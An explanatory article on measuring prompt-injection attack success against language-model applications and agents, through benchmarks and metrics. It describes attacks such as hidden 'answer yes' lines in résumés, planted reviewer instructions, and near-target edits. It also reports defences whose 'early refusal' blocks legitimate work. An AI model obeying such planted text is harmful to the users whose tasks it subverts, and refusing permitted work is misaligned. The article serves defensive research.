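# Defining attack success for language model tasks other than conversation

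## Why refusal is the wrong test for many tasks

The attack success rate (ASR) of a language model is the share of attack trials that a researcher scores as successful. Researchers use it to compare models, rank attacks and judge defences. The figure has no meaning without a definition of "successful". Under the most familiar definition, which comes from chatbot tests, an attack succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request that it should have refused.

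Many language models now do work other than conversation, such as sorting email, summarizing web pages, pulling figures out of documents and, as agents, operating software tools. The person who sets such a task wants it done correctly, even if somebody has tampered with the material, so they learn very little from whether the model refused.

### Trusted instructions and untrusted data

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. An application that uses a model usually assembles the prompt from two parts. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls them the instruction prompt and the data. The instruction states the task, and the data are the text the model has to work on. The data often come from outside the application, such as a social media post to check for spam or a French web page to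 translate. If s is the instruction, x the data and f the model, the application returns f(s ⊕ x) to the user, where ⊕ joins the two strings. In September 2022, the developer Simon Willison showed how simple such an application can be with the example of a translation service that consisted of a fixed sentence followed by whatever the user typed.

The two strings differ in authority. A trusted instruction is what the user or the application's developer tells the model to do. Untrusted data is text that the model must process but whose author has no authority to instruct the model. A web page can be entirely accurate and still be untrusted in this sense.

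Agents repeatedly mix trusted and untrusted text. An agent runs a model in a loop where the model chooses a tool, the software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes the developer's and user's prompts as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, and notes that they all sit in a single context. Separators mark the boundaries between them, but the model processes the whole context as one sequence.

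A database can prevent this kind of mixing by taking a query and its data separately, so that it never executes the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

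### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in a model's input to redirect the model. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection when the text sits inside untrusted data. Willison (2024) complained that people often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, which distinguish the two by what the attacker subverts. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model itself, while prompt injection targets an application through the untrusted text that the application joins to its developer's prompt.

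*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts more weight on who the attacker is. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, who wants to get round restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusals. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who alters a document or web page that the system will later read, and it often harms the primary user.

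The line between jailbreaks and prompt injections is not always clear. Willison's series of posts *Prompt injection* describes a translation application that talks like a pirate when its user asks it to. The user is the attacker, but the attack targets the developer's instruction and involves no safety filter. NIST calls such cases direct prompt injection. An attacker can also plant jailbreak wording in a web page. For scoring, the most important difference is that the request itself is hostile in a jailbreak, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user's request is legitimate and only the data are hostile.

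### Why jailbreak studies reward refusal

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the usual procedure of a jailbreak test. The researcher starts from a set of harmful base prompts, for example a request for help in making a phishing website. The attack alters each prompt P, or the model's settings, and the model returns a response R. A judge J then looks at R in the light of P and gives a 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and a 0 if it does not. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for certain strings. In the simplest case, with one response to each of n prompts, the result is an average:

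ASR = (1/n) Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

A model should refuse to help with a phishing site, since refusing harms nobody who has a good purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies accordingly equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, but that researchers increasingly question this practice.

The reasoning holds only for base prompts that are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 prompts from an earlier evaluation of jailbreaks and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the model providers' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. In that evaluation, the judge had scored between 31 and 52 per cent of the 160 unaltered prompts as successes, depending on the model. Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, at the two ends of that range, are old models, but the problem is unrelated to their age. Some of those "successes" were ordinary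 answers to harmless questions. So the refusal test can go wrong even for chatbots when the set includes a harmless request, and in tests of indirect prompt injection the user's requests are normally all harmless.

### Five answers to one question

Liu and colleagues give an example from hiring. An employer uses a language model to screen résumés. The trusted instruction asks the model to answer yes or no to whether the applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a machine learning library. The untrusted data is the text of the résumé. One applicant, who has only a year's experience, has added a line telling the model to answer yes, perhaps in lettering that a human reader would not notice. The applicant controls only the résumé, not the question or the model.

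Here are five responses the model might return. Under the refusal test, an attack fails if the model declines and succeeds otherwise.

| Response | Refusal test | What the employer gets |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Attack succeeded | The right answer |
| "Yes" | Attack succeeded | The wrong answer, and the one the applicant wanted |
| "I can't help with that" | Attack failed | No answer |
| A paragraph about gardening | Attack succeeded | No answer |
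| "No", with a warning that the résumé contains an instruction to the model | Attack succeeded | The right answer, and a reason to look at this résumé again |

The test's result differs from the employer's judgment on three of the five responses. The worst case is the plain "no", which is exactly what the employer asked for. The test counts it as a failure of the model because a jailbreak study treats doing what the user asks as a failure. The "no" with a warning also counts as a failure, unless the scorer is a string search and the warning happens to contain a phrase like "I cannot follow", in which case it passes for an irrelevant reason. Otherwise, only the refusal passes, and it gives the employer no answer.

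Suppose the employer receives 100 such résumés, all from unqualified applicants. The ASR is 100 per cent both for a model that correctly answers "no" every time and for a model that every applicant fools, so it cannot distinguish the two. A model that refuses to assess any of the résumés has an ASR of zero, even though it has screened nobody for the employer.

The model should refuse the planted instruction and not the employer's question, but it can do so without writing a refusal. If it ignores the planted line and answers "no", the scorer has to check whether it carried out the line. The scorer is then testing whether the attacker got what the attacker wanted, which is the criterion that Liu and colleagues put into formulas, and it no longer matters whether the response contains a refusal.

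A better argument for refusal appeals to caution. A false "yes" may put an unqualified person through to interview, whereas a refusal sends the résumé back to a human, which an employer might well prefer. This is a reason to rank refusal above a false "yes", but not above a correct "no", and the preference weakens as refusals become more frequent. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences for agents and found that some of those that restrict the agent's actions resort to "early refusal", which leaves the agent unusable for complex tasks. Such a defence would score very well on the refusal test. Some attackers also want a refusal, such as a rival who would like a competitor's application to go unread.

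### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security researchers have long had terms for the kind of harm the employer could suffer. The NIST taxonomy (current edition March 2025) sorts attacks by the property the attacker tries to violate, and its definitions fit the résumé case fairly closely.

In an integrity violation, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and to produce output that suits the attacker's objective. The false "yes" meets both conditions. The paragraph about gardening meets only the first, because the applicant wanted a "yes" and did not get it. In a slide presentation, Vassilev, the taxonomy's first author, describes integrity violations more loosely as those that "cause incorrect model output", which would include the gardening paragraph. Researchers studying prompt injection have to choose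 between the narrow definition and the broad one, and their choice may change the ASR they report.

An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to what the system produces or does. If the planted line causes the model to refuse, the employer has lost availability for that résumé. Vassilev and colleagues include in this category attacks that leave a model unable to generate helpful output and attacks that block a single capability, such as search.

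The third property is confidentiality. NIST classifies attacks on it as "privacy compromise" because researchers in this field use "privacy" to mean both privacy and confidentiality. This category covers unauthorized access to restricted information, including information the model can reach while it works. For example, if the model had access to other applicants' details, a résumé could contain an instruction to reveal them.

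The taxonomy has a fourth heading for generative models, misuse enablement, which covers attacks that get around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use, including jailbreaks that defeat refusals. For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues list violations of availability, integrity and privacy, but leave the list open by saying "at least three". Refusal is a sensible measure for misuse, but it doesn't fit the résumé attack, which threatens the other properties.

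Researchers have not studied those properties equally. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, published up to October 2025, and counted 30 on attacks against integrity, 4 against confidentiality and 2 against availability. The count excludes papers on jailbreaking agents. It reflects what researchers chose to write about, so it doesn't estimate how often each kind of attack occurs.

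### What the employer needs instead

Three requirements follow from the example. The first is that the answer must match the facts in the résumé, and the false "yes" does not. However, a correct answer does not prove that the attack had no effect. If the applicant really had worked with PyTorch for three years, "yes" would have been both the correct answer and the one the planted line was written to produce. Nobody could tell from that word alone whether the model had relied on the applicant's experience or followed the planted line.

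The second is fidelity to the task. The model must do the job that the trusted instruction set. The refusal and the paragraph about gardening both fail, though neither contains a false statement about the applicant. Fidelity includes the form of the answer, so the fifth response is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A person reading "no" with a warning will be glad of the warning, but a program that expects a single word may reject the whole reply, leaving the employer no better off than with a refusal. Whether the warning is a merit or a defect depends on what the developer asked for, so a scorer needs to know that before the trial starts.

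The third requirement is that there be no side effects, meaning no action or lasting change that the task did not call for. This matters mainly when the model has tools, since the problem hardly arises for an application that can only print "yes" or "no". Vassilev and colleagues note that a hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the one its user set. If it does both, a test that scores only the reply can miss the attack. In a case Willison imagined in 2023, an email assistant receives a message telling it to forward the user's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete the evidence. The assistant could do this and still write the summary its user asked for. Similarly, a screening application with access to the employer's email could answer "no", correctly and in the required form, and also send the applicant an invitation to interview.

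## Success as completion of the attacker's task

In 2023, Liu and colleagues defined attack success by whether the attacker got what they wanted, and proposed a set of measures for it. Several later benchmarks use the same criterion with different measures.

### The target task and the injected task

In this framework, a task is an instruction together with some data. The target task is the one the user wants done, with instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The injected task is the one the attacker wants done, with instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. The attacker replaces xᵗ with compromised data:

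x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

Here A is the attack, which combines the three texts into one. The application then returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) instead of f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ). Liu and colleagues define a prompt injection attack as modifying the data so that the application accomplishes "an injected task instead of the target task".

In the résumé example, the injected instruction is "Print" and the injected data is "yes". The attacker may choose any task, and the distinction between instruction and data is clearer in a task such as summarizing a document. The injected task can even be the same kind as the target task, which makes success harder to score.

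Whether a sentence counts as an injected instruction depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content to summarize if the user wants a summary of the document, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked an agent to carry out the document's instructions. A scorer therefore needs the trusted instruction to determine whether the sentence is an attack.

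### Three measures

Liu and colleagues start with how well a model does a task when nobody interferes, which they call performance under no attacks (PNA):

PNA = (1/|D|) Σ M[f(s ⊕ x), y]

D is a set of examples, each with a text x and a correct answer y, and M is the usual score for the task. In classification, M is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. For summarization, M is Rouge-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference summary. For grammar correction, M is GLEU, which also measures overlap with a reference. PNA-T is the figure for the target task, and PNA-I is the figure for the injected task.

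The attack success value (ASV) is the model's performance on the injected task when that task arrives inside the data of the target task. Over n pairs of target and injected examples,

ASV = (1/n) Σ Mᵉ[f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), yᵉ]

where yᵉ is the correct answer to the injected task and Mᵉ is the score for that task. The weakness of this measure is that a model that is bad at the injected task gets a low ASV even if the attacker controls it completely. The matching rate (MR) corrects for this by replacing yᵉ with whatever the same model answers when it receives the injected task directly:

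MR = (1/n) Σ Mᵉ[f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), f(sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ)]

Suppose the user wants messages sorted into "spam" and "not spam", and the injected task asks whether some other text is hateful, "yes" or "no". In 72 of 100 trials, the application returns the "yes" or "no" that the model would give if asked directly, so the user's message goes unsorted. In the other 28, it returns "spam" or "not spam". Of the 72 answers to the attacker's question, 64 are correct, so the matching rate is 0.72 and the attack success value is 0.64. The attack also works in the eight trials with wrong answers, which are wrong only because the model isn't good enough at detecting hate.

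The matching rate (MR) only approximates how often the model follows the injected task, because a model that follows it but gives a different answer than when asked directly counts as a mismatch. This probably explains some odd GPT-4 results. For example, when the injected task was duplicate sentence detection and the target task was spam detection, the ASV was 0.75 but the MR was only 0.66. PNA-I is only roughly an upper bound on ASV, though Liu and colleagues describe it as one. GPT-4 scored 0.94 on sentiment analysis when asked directly and as much as 0.97 when the task was injected. Each figure comes from 100 sampled pairs, so a difference this small is weak evidence of a real effect.

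### The results from 2023

The experiment used seven tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam and summarizing. Each served as both a target task and an injected task, giving 49 pairings. The ten models ranged from Llama 2 7B Chat to GPT-4. Liu and colleagues tried five attacks. The strongest combined the methods of the other four and averaged an ASV of 0.62 and an MR of 0.78 over all models and pairings. These models are long out of date, so the averages are mainly of historical interest.

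The gap between average ASV and average MR varied a lot by injected task. For sentiment analysis, ASV was 0.89 and MR was 0.90. For summarization, they were 0.34 and 0.67. ASV for summarization can be low even when a model obeys the injected request. GPT-4 scored only 0.41 on summarization when asked directly, and between 0.38 and 0.42 under attack, so the attack barely reduced the quality of its summaries. ASV for summaries is an average of word overlaps, so an ASV of 0.41 doesn't mean that 41 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

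Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and ASV. Model size also had a correlation of 0.64 with the matching rate, which suggests that larger models switched to the injected task more often, rather than only doing it better once they had switched. Liu and colleagues suspected that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following the attacker's.

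Both measures require an injected task whose output can be compared with a reference answer, but many real attackers set tasks that have no such answer. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2023 datasets simplistic and the metrics impractical. In one of its examples, an attacker induces a travel planner to recommend a malicious hotel site, a task with no correct answer to score against. The paper counts an attack as successful if the output is relevant to the injected task and does not refuse it. A language model makes both judgments, and it agreed with the paper's manual labels 92 per cent of the time.

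This criterion is easier to apply to realistic goals, but a model's refusals can lower the attack success rate (ASR) for reasons unrelated to injection. On GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 43.1 per cent of the time when the injected task was harmless and 10.3 per cent when it broke the providers' usage policies. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's safety training. If they are right, the lower rate is weak evidence of whether the model can tell instructions from data, because it would presumably have refused many of the same requests from its user.

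### When both tasks are of the same type

Suppose the target task and the injected task are both spam detection, and the correct label for both messages is "not spam". If the application returns "not spam", nobody can tell which message it classified. The same problem arises when a qualified applicant's résumé contains a planted "yes".

When the user's task and the attacker's task are the same kind of classification, Liu and colleagues chose examples whose correct labels differ, so that the model's answer shows which task it completed. In spam and hate detection, the user's message is always spam or hateful and the attacker's is always innocent, because a real attacker would want a bad message to pass as a good one and would hardly ever want the reverse.

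The model's ordinary mistakes can also be counted as successful attacks. If the user's message is spam and the application returns "not spam", the attack may have worked, or the model may have misjudged the message on its own. With no attack, GPT-4 classified 92 per cent of the spam-detection examples correctly. If it was equally accurate on the spam messages alone, it would have labelled about eight of every 100 "not spam" anyway, and the ASV would have counted them as successes.

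### Outputs that suit the attacker by chance

The remedy is to run the same test without the attack and apply the same success criterion. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark for long documents, reports this baseline next to every attack. The benchmark has four tasks: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarizing an email thread and drafting a reply. The attacker's main goals are a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, a rating of "qualified" for the applicant, approval of the code change, and a particular link in the email summary.

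Since a model may approve the code or praise the paper for its own reasons, only the excess over the baseline is evidence that the attack had an effect:

excess = ASR with the attack − ASR without it

Results for GPT-4o, an older model, show why the ASR needs to be compared with a baseline. The model approved 27 per cent of the code changes when nobody had tampered with them, and the same share when the attacker had inserted a plain request for approval. The ASR was 0.27, but there is no sign that the request had any effect. When the planted text claimed to come from somebody in authority, the rate rose to 0.89, which is 0.62 above the baseline. The same attack on the much newer GPT-5.6 had an average ASR of 0.61 over the four jobs against a baseline of 0.08, so most of the successes the scorer counted there were due to the attack.

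The baseline depends mainly on how specific the attacker's goal is. For the email task, it was zero or near zero for every model, because a model would almost never produce the attacker's link by chance. It can be large for a decision with two possible outcomes. Some goals need the correction far more than others, and an average over several goals can hide this difference.

Subtracting the rate without an attack from the rate with one is unreliable when samples are small. Each job has 100 synthetic cases, and *LongPIBench* reports a 95 per cent confidence interval for a single rate of about plus or minus 9.6 percentage points at its widest. GPT-4.1 approved 27 per cent of the code changes without an attack and 30 per cent with the plain request, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

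A defence can also change the baseline, in which case the excess alone can mislead and readers need both rates. In the code review task, the older Llama 3.1 8B had a baseline of 0.13 and an ASR of 0.94 under attack, an excess of 0.81. With a defence that repeats the trusted instruction after the data, the baseline was 0.28 and the ASR 0.92, an excess of 0.64. The excess fell by 17 points, mostly because the model approved more code that nobody had tampered with. The attacker's chance of approval fell by only 2 points.

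### Attacks that stay on the user's task

The words "instead of" in the 2023 definition suggest a model that drops the user's task and takes up another. Chang and colleagues treat this as only one possibility. Their taxonomy sorts attacks along nine dimensions, including whether an injection aims to disrupt or preserve the user's task and whether it is on the user's topic. For example, an instruction to add an advertising link to an otherwise good summary preserves the user's task. If it succeeds, the application accomplishes both the injected task and the target task.

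The formulas of Liu and colleagues would count a response that completes both tasks as a success. ASV and MR test whether the model did what the attacker wanted, but neither contains the correct answer to the target task, so they don't check whether the model did the injected task "instead of" the target task. This made little difference in 2023, when most of the tasks called for a single label and a model could hardly answer two questions at once. It matters more for longer outputs. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps similar wording in its definition, under which the response must complete the injected task "rather than the target task". Yet one of its four kinds of attack embeds promotional content, which can appear in a response that also completes the target task.

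The definition is hardest to apply when the attacker wants the user's own task done slightly wrong. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses the term near-target prompt injection for attacks that seek responses designed to resemble legitimate answers while introducing incorrect or harmful changes. In the paper's example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give the time as 10 a.m. and the place as Room 3. The notes also contain the organizer's private phone number, which the user wants left out. An attacker could add an instruction to abandon the announcement and print "HACKED", whereas a near-target attacker would ask for an announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m., or for an accurate one that includes the phone number.

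The definition, which requires the model to accomplish the injected task instead of the target task, covers the "11 a.m." case only if completing a task includes doing it correctly. If the target task is just to write an announcement, the model that wrote "11 a.m." completed both tasks. Even with correctness required, the definition fails when the attacker wants a harmful addition to work that the model does correctly, as with the advertising link, because the model again completes both tasks.

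Gong and colleagues built a benchmark, NTBench, to test whether models that resist cruder attacks also resist subtler ones. For each legitimate task, they took an acceptable answer or action as a reference. A language model proposed small departures from this reference, along with instructions meant to cause them. One track covers incorrect departures and the other covers harmful ones, and a single departure can belong to both. For example, in one banking task the user wants to schedule a recurring payment of 50 on 1 April. The incorrect version moves the date to 2 April, and the harmful version raises the amount to 51.

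They checked the proposals, because changing a good answer may produce another good answer. They then ran the attacks on seven models, using ten sets of language tasks and two existing test suites for agents, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each case allowed three attempts and counted as a success if any of them succeeded. For comparison, they also ran three attacks per case with fixed targets unrelated to the user's request, such as displaying a false error message. On the language tasks, the percentages of cases with at least one success were as follows.

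| Model | Fixed target | Near target, incorrect | Near target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |

Fixed-target attacks succeed at nearly the same rate against GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but attacks with incorrect near targets succeed more than three times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection, does well against fixed targets and poorly against incorrect near targets. In the agent tests, near-target attacks also succeed more often than fixed-target attacks against every model. Success rates for incorrect targets range from 7.5 to 32.4 per cent on AgentDojo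 and from 16.5 to 43.4 per cent on AgentDyn.

The choice of comparison probably explains part of the gap. Gong and colleagues drew the fixed-target instructions at random from a pool that Geng and colleagues had written to fit particular documents, so many of them landed in documents they didn't fit. One example pairs a question about the adrenal gland with a request to log in at a site named after a basketball league. A fixed target that suited its surroundings might have done better. The success checks in the agent tests also differed. For near targets that involved a tool, an attack succeeded if the model called the right tool with the right details, whereas for fixed targets, success depended on the resulting state of the environment.

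The near targets were mostly sound. Three experts examined a sample of 600 and confirmed by majority vote that 86.7 to 98.0 per cent were incorrect or harmful, depending on the track and setting. On the language tasks, the model that judged success agreed with the experts in 91 to 93 per cent of cases.

Gong and colleagues compare each attempt with a clean run, in which the model does the same task without the attack, and count the attempt as a failure if the specified departure also appears there. This is stricter than reporting a raw rate, but a single clean run doesn't rule out chance. If a model approved code at random 27 per cent of the time, an attack with no effect would still appear to succeed in about 20 per cent of cases (0.27 × 0.73), because the model would happen to approve the code in the attacked run but not in the clean one. Such false successes are much less likely for a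 departure as specific as "11 a.m.", and Gong and colleagues turned off random variation in the models' outputs where possible.

The closer the injected task is to the target task, the less the attacker needs an instruction. An attacker who wants a model to give a false answer can simply state the falsehood as fact in the document. Geng and colleagues point out that prompt injection can reduce to disinformation in this way when the two tasks align, and that many defences then fail. In 2023, Liu and colleagues classed an input as an adversarial prompt, a different kind of attack, if it leaves the model on its original task but makes its answer incorrect. Yet their own account of the attacker's goals includes "a limited modification" of the correct response, such as "non-spam" for "spam". The distinction seems to depend on whether the attacker planted an instruction, and the user who receives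 the wrong answer has no reason to care about that.

### Targeted and untargeted success

An attack achieves targeted success if it produces the specific result the attacker wanted, and untargeted success if it spoils the user's task in any way. ASV, MR and NTBench all measure targeted success. If the attacker wants a workshop announcement to say 11 a.m., and the model writes 10 a.m. but gives the wrong room, Gong and colleagues do not count the attack as a success, even though the announcement is useless to attendees.

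When an attacker wants a wrong label from a classifier that returns only one, every targeted success is also an untargeted one. A filter that returns "not spam" for a spam message has failed to return "spam". This doesn't hold for longer outputs. An accurate email summary that includes the attacker's link is a targeted success but not an untargeted one, because the user still gets the summary. If the model writes a paragraph about gardening instead of the summary, the attack is only an untargeted success. Neither success rate can therefore be calculated from the other.

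The targeted rate is the better guide to what an attacker could gain, but it can make a bad defence look excellent. Cui and colleagues tested a defence that encodes the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish that text from its instructions. On Llama 3 8B, another older model, this cut the average ASR from 29.87 per cent to 0.08 per cent, but the model often failed to decode the text and returned meaningless responses. Liu and colleagues had found a similar problem when they paraphrased the data before GPT-4 processed it. With grammar correction as the target task, the average ASV fell from 0.73 to 0.46, but GPT-4's grammar correction score without an attack fell from 0.48 to 0.01.

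## Correct output in classification, scoring and extraction

Measures of targeted success do not depend on the correct answer to the user's task. When that answer is known, as with the label of a message or the total on an invoice, researchers can check the output against it.

### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy is the share of inputs to which a classifier gives the true label. Accuracy under attack is the same share after an attacker has edited the inputs. If x̃ᵢ is the edited version of input xᵢ, yᵢ is the true label and f is the classifier,

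accuracy under attack = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x̃ᵢ) = yᵢ]

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The attack success rate (ASR) of a classifier usually covers only the inputs that it labels correctly when nobody interferes:

ASR = (inputs correct without the attack but wrong with it) / (inputs correct without the attack)

Suppose a filter labels 90 of 100 messages correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 90. The ASR is 60/90, or 67 per cent, and accuracy under attack is 30 per cent, assuming the attack corrects none of the ten original mistakes. Dividing all 70 errors by 100 messages would count as attack successes ten errors that the filter makes anyway.

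A drawback of this restriction is that each model is tested on different inputs. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and then repeated the reviews with a hidden instruction to be positive. They measured the attack only on papers that the model had scored below 8 out of 10 without it. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and very generous reviewer, had scored only about 20 of the roughly 300 NeurIPS papers below 8, and the attack raised its score on all of them. GPT-5.4-mini had scored nearly all 300 below 8, and the attack raised 22.1 per cent of those scores. The success rates of 100 and 22.1 per cent therefore come from largely different sets of papers.

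A poor classifier can also have a low ASR. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models as résumé screeners. When they removed the evidence for three required qualifications, Nemotron 3 Ultra shortlisted the applicant less often for only 2 of 14 jobs. It apparently shortlisted many people who lacked the qualifications. The ASR excludes these people because they don't need an attack to be shortlisted, but they still lower the model's accuracy, so readers need both figures.

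As with Gong and colleagues' single clean runs, one run without the attack does not rule out chance, because a model may get an input right once and wrong the next time. Running the model again on the unedited inputs would show how much of the ASR is due to this variation.

### The true label has to survive the edit

If somebody changes "the film was dull" to "the film was delightful" and a sentiment classifier switches from negative to positive, the classifier is right both times. An edit is an attack on the classifier only if the original label is still true afterwards.

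Research on adversarial text, meaning text edited to make a model err, has shown that this condition often fails. TextFooler, an attack that Di Jin and colleagues published in 2020, replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, and relies on automatic similarity scores to preserve the meaning. John Morris and colleagues found that year that edits by TextFooler and a similar attack often changed the meaning. When they tightened the similarity limits to match what human readers accepted, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. In 2021, Boxin Wang and colleagues, who built the AdvGLUE benchmark, reported that about 90 percent of the examples from existing attacks were invalid because the edits changed the meaning or misled human annotators too.

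A planted instruction usually passes this test. "Return SHORTLIST" is not evidence about an applicant, so adding it to a résumé does not make an unqualified applicant qualified. Hidden claims are harder to judge. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can read but people cannot see, and flagged about 1 per cent of them. In over 90 per cent of those, the hidden text contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

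Adding a hidden "10 years Python experience" to a résumé makes "yes" the correct label if the task is to say whether the résumé mentions ten years' experience. If the task is to say whether the applicant has that experience, the correct label depends on the applicant's career, and no edit can change it. Researchers have to decide which task they are testing before scoring, and employers almost always care about the applicant's career. Some attacks target the job requirements instead. The taxonomy in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) includes hidden text that contradicts or overrides them. This doesn't change the correct label, because an applicant has no authority to change the requirements.

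The labels may be doubtful even before the attack. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test in which models, with no attack, scored ICLR-rejected papers from a public archive above the borderline for acceptance. The likely reason is that authors tend to post only the rejected papers they think are strong, and often improve them first, so the label "reject" belongs to an earlier version. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own résumés with known qualifications. They then asked 15 experts to compare pairs that differed in one qualification. The experts agreed with the intended order in 79.6 per cent of judgments, which is good support for the design, although about one judgment in five did not match the answer key.

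### Which errors help the attacker

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, but an attacker usually wants only one kind. Suppose a filter receives 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and two attacks affect it as follows.

| | Spam blocked | Spam passed | Legitimate passed | Legitimate blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 5 | 98 | 2 | 96.5% |
| Attack A | 65 | 35 | 98 | 2 | 81.5% |
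| Attack B | 95 | 5 | 68 | 32 | 81.5% |

Both attacks reduce accuracy by 15 percentage points. Attack A helps a spammer by delivering 30 more spam messages. Attack B doesn't, though it would help somebody who wanted the filter's owner to miss important mail. For a spammer, the relevant ASR is the share of correctly blocked spam that gets through once the attack is added. This is 30 out of 95, or 32 per cent, for attack A and zero for attack B.

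The direction of the error also determines which inputs to attack. A spammer controls only the spam, so a test that also edits legitimate messages includes attacks the spammer could not make. In hiring, an applicant wants to turn a rejection into a place on the shortlist, while a dishonest insider might want the reverse. Roy and colleagues tested insider requests in both directions and counted a reversal only if it went the way the attacker wanted.

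### Scores that rise

Many systems, such as automated reviewers of scientific papers, return a number instead of a label. Nobody knows a paper's true score, so researchers measure how much the reviewer's score changes when the attack is added.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, all now old. The main dataset had 523 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023. Each model scored a paper from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers added up the scores. Their five attacks contained no instructions to the model. Two introduced small errors in spelling or punctuation, two (including TextFooler) replaced words, and one rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible. For each paper, the attack tried many edits to passages that the model's review had echoed and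 kept the version with the highest total score.

An attack counted as successful if the total rose by at least one point. The attack success rate ranged from 71 to 92 per cent, depending on the attack and the model. The average rise was between 2.36 and 4.73 points.

A one-point threshold is lenient when the total ranges from 8 to 80, because raising a single aspect from 6 to 7 meets it. Even the largest average rise is about 0.6 points per aspect. Lin and colleagues do not report how many of these rises would have changed a decision to accept or reject.

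The rises were statistically significant for every attack (p < 0.05) under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the differences between each paper's two scores by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain.

The Wilcoxon test cannot rule out that the search itself raised the scores. The attacks queried the model between 25 and 69 times per paper on average, with settings that allowed some random variation in its answers. Suppose rescoring an unchanged paper had a 10 per cent chance of adding a point. The chance of at least one such rise in 40 attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent. Keeping the best score would then produce a rise for nearly every paper, and that rise would be highly significant on the Wilcoxon test. Lin and colleagues report no repeated scoring of unedited papers, so it is hard to say how much of the rise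 came from the edits. Rescoring both the chosen version and the original would have shown this.

Some of the edits may also have changed the meaning. In one example, a word-replacement attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical claim. The average similarity score for that attack was above 0.98 out of 1, so a high score is weak evidence that the meaning survived. This change probably wouldn't affect the assessment a paper deserves, but the similarity score isn't enough to tell whether the model was fooled.

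Later work shows how much the criterion matters. Li and colleagues judged one attack, a hidden instruction to write only a positive review, by three criteria: whether the paper's score rose at all, whether it reached 8, and whether the review contained fewer negative cues. These are some of the results, in per cent, for NeurIPS papers that each model had scored below 8 without the attack.

| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 | Fewer negative cues |
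|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4 | 94.1 | 35.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.1 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |

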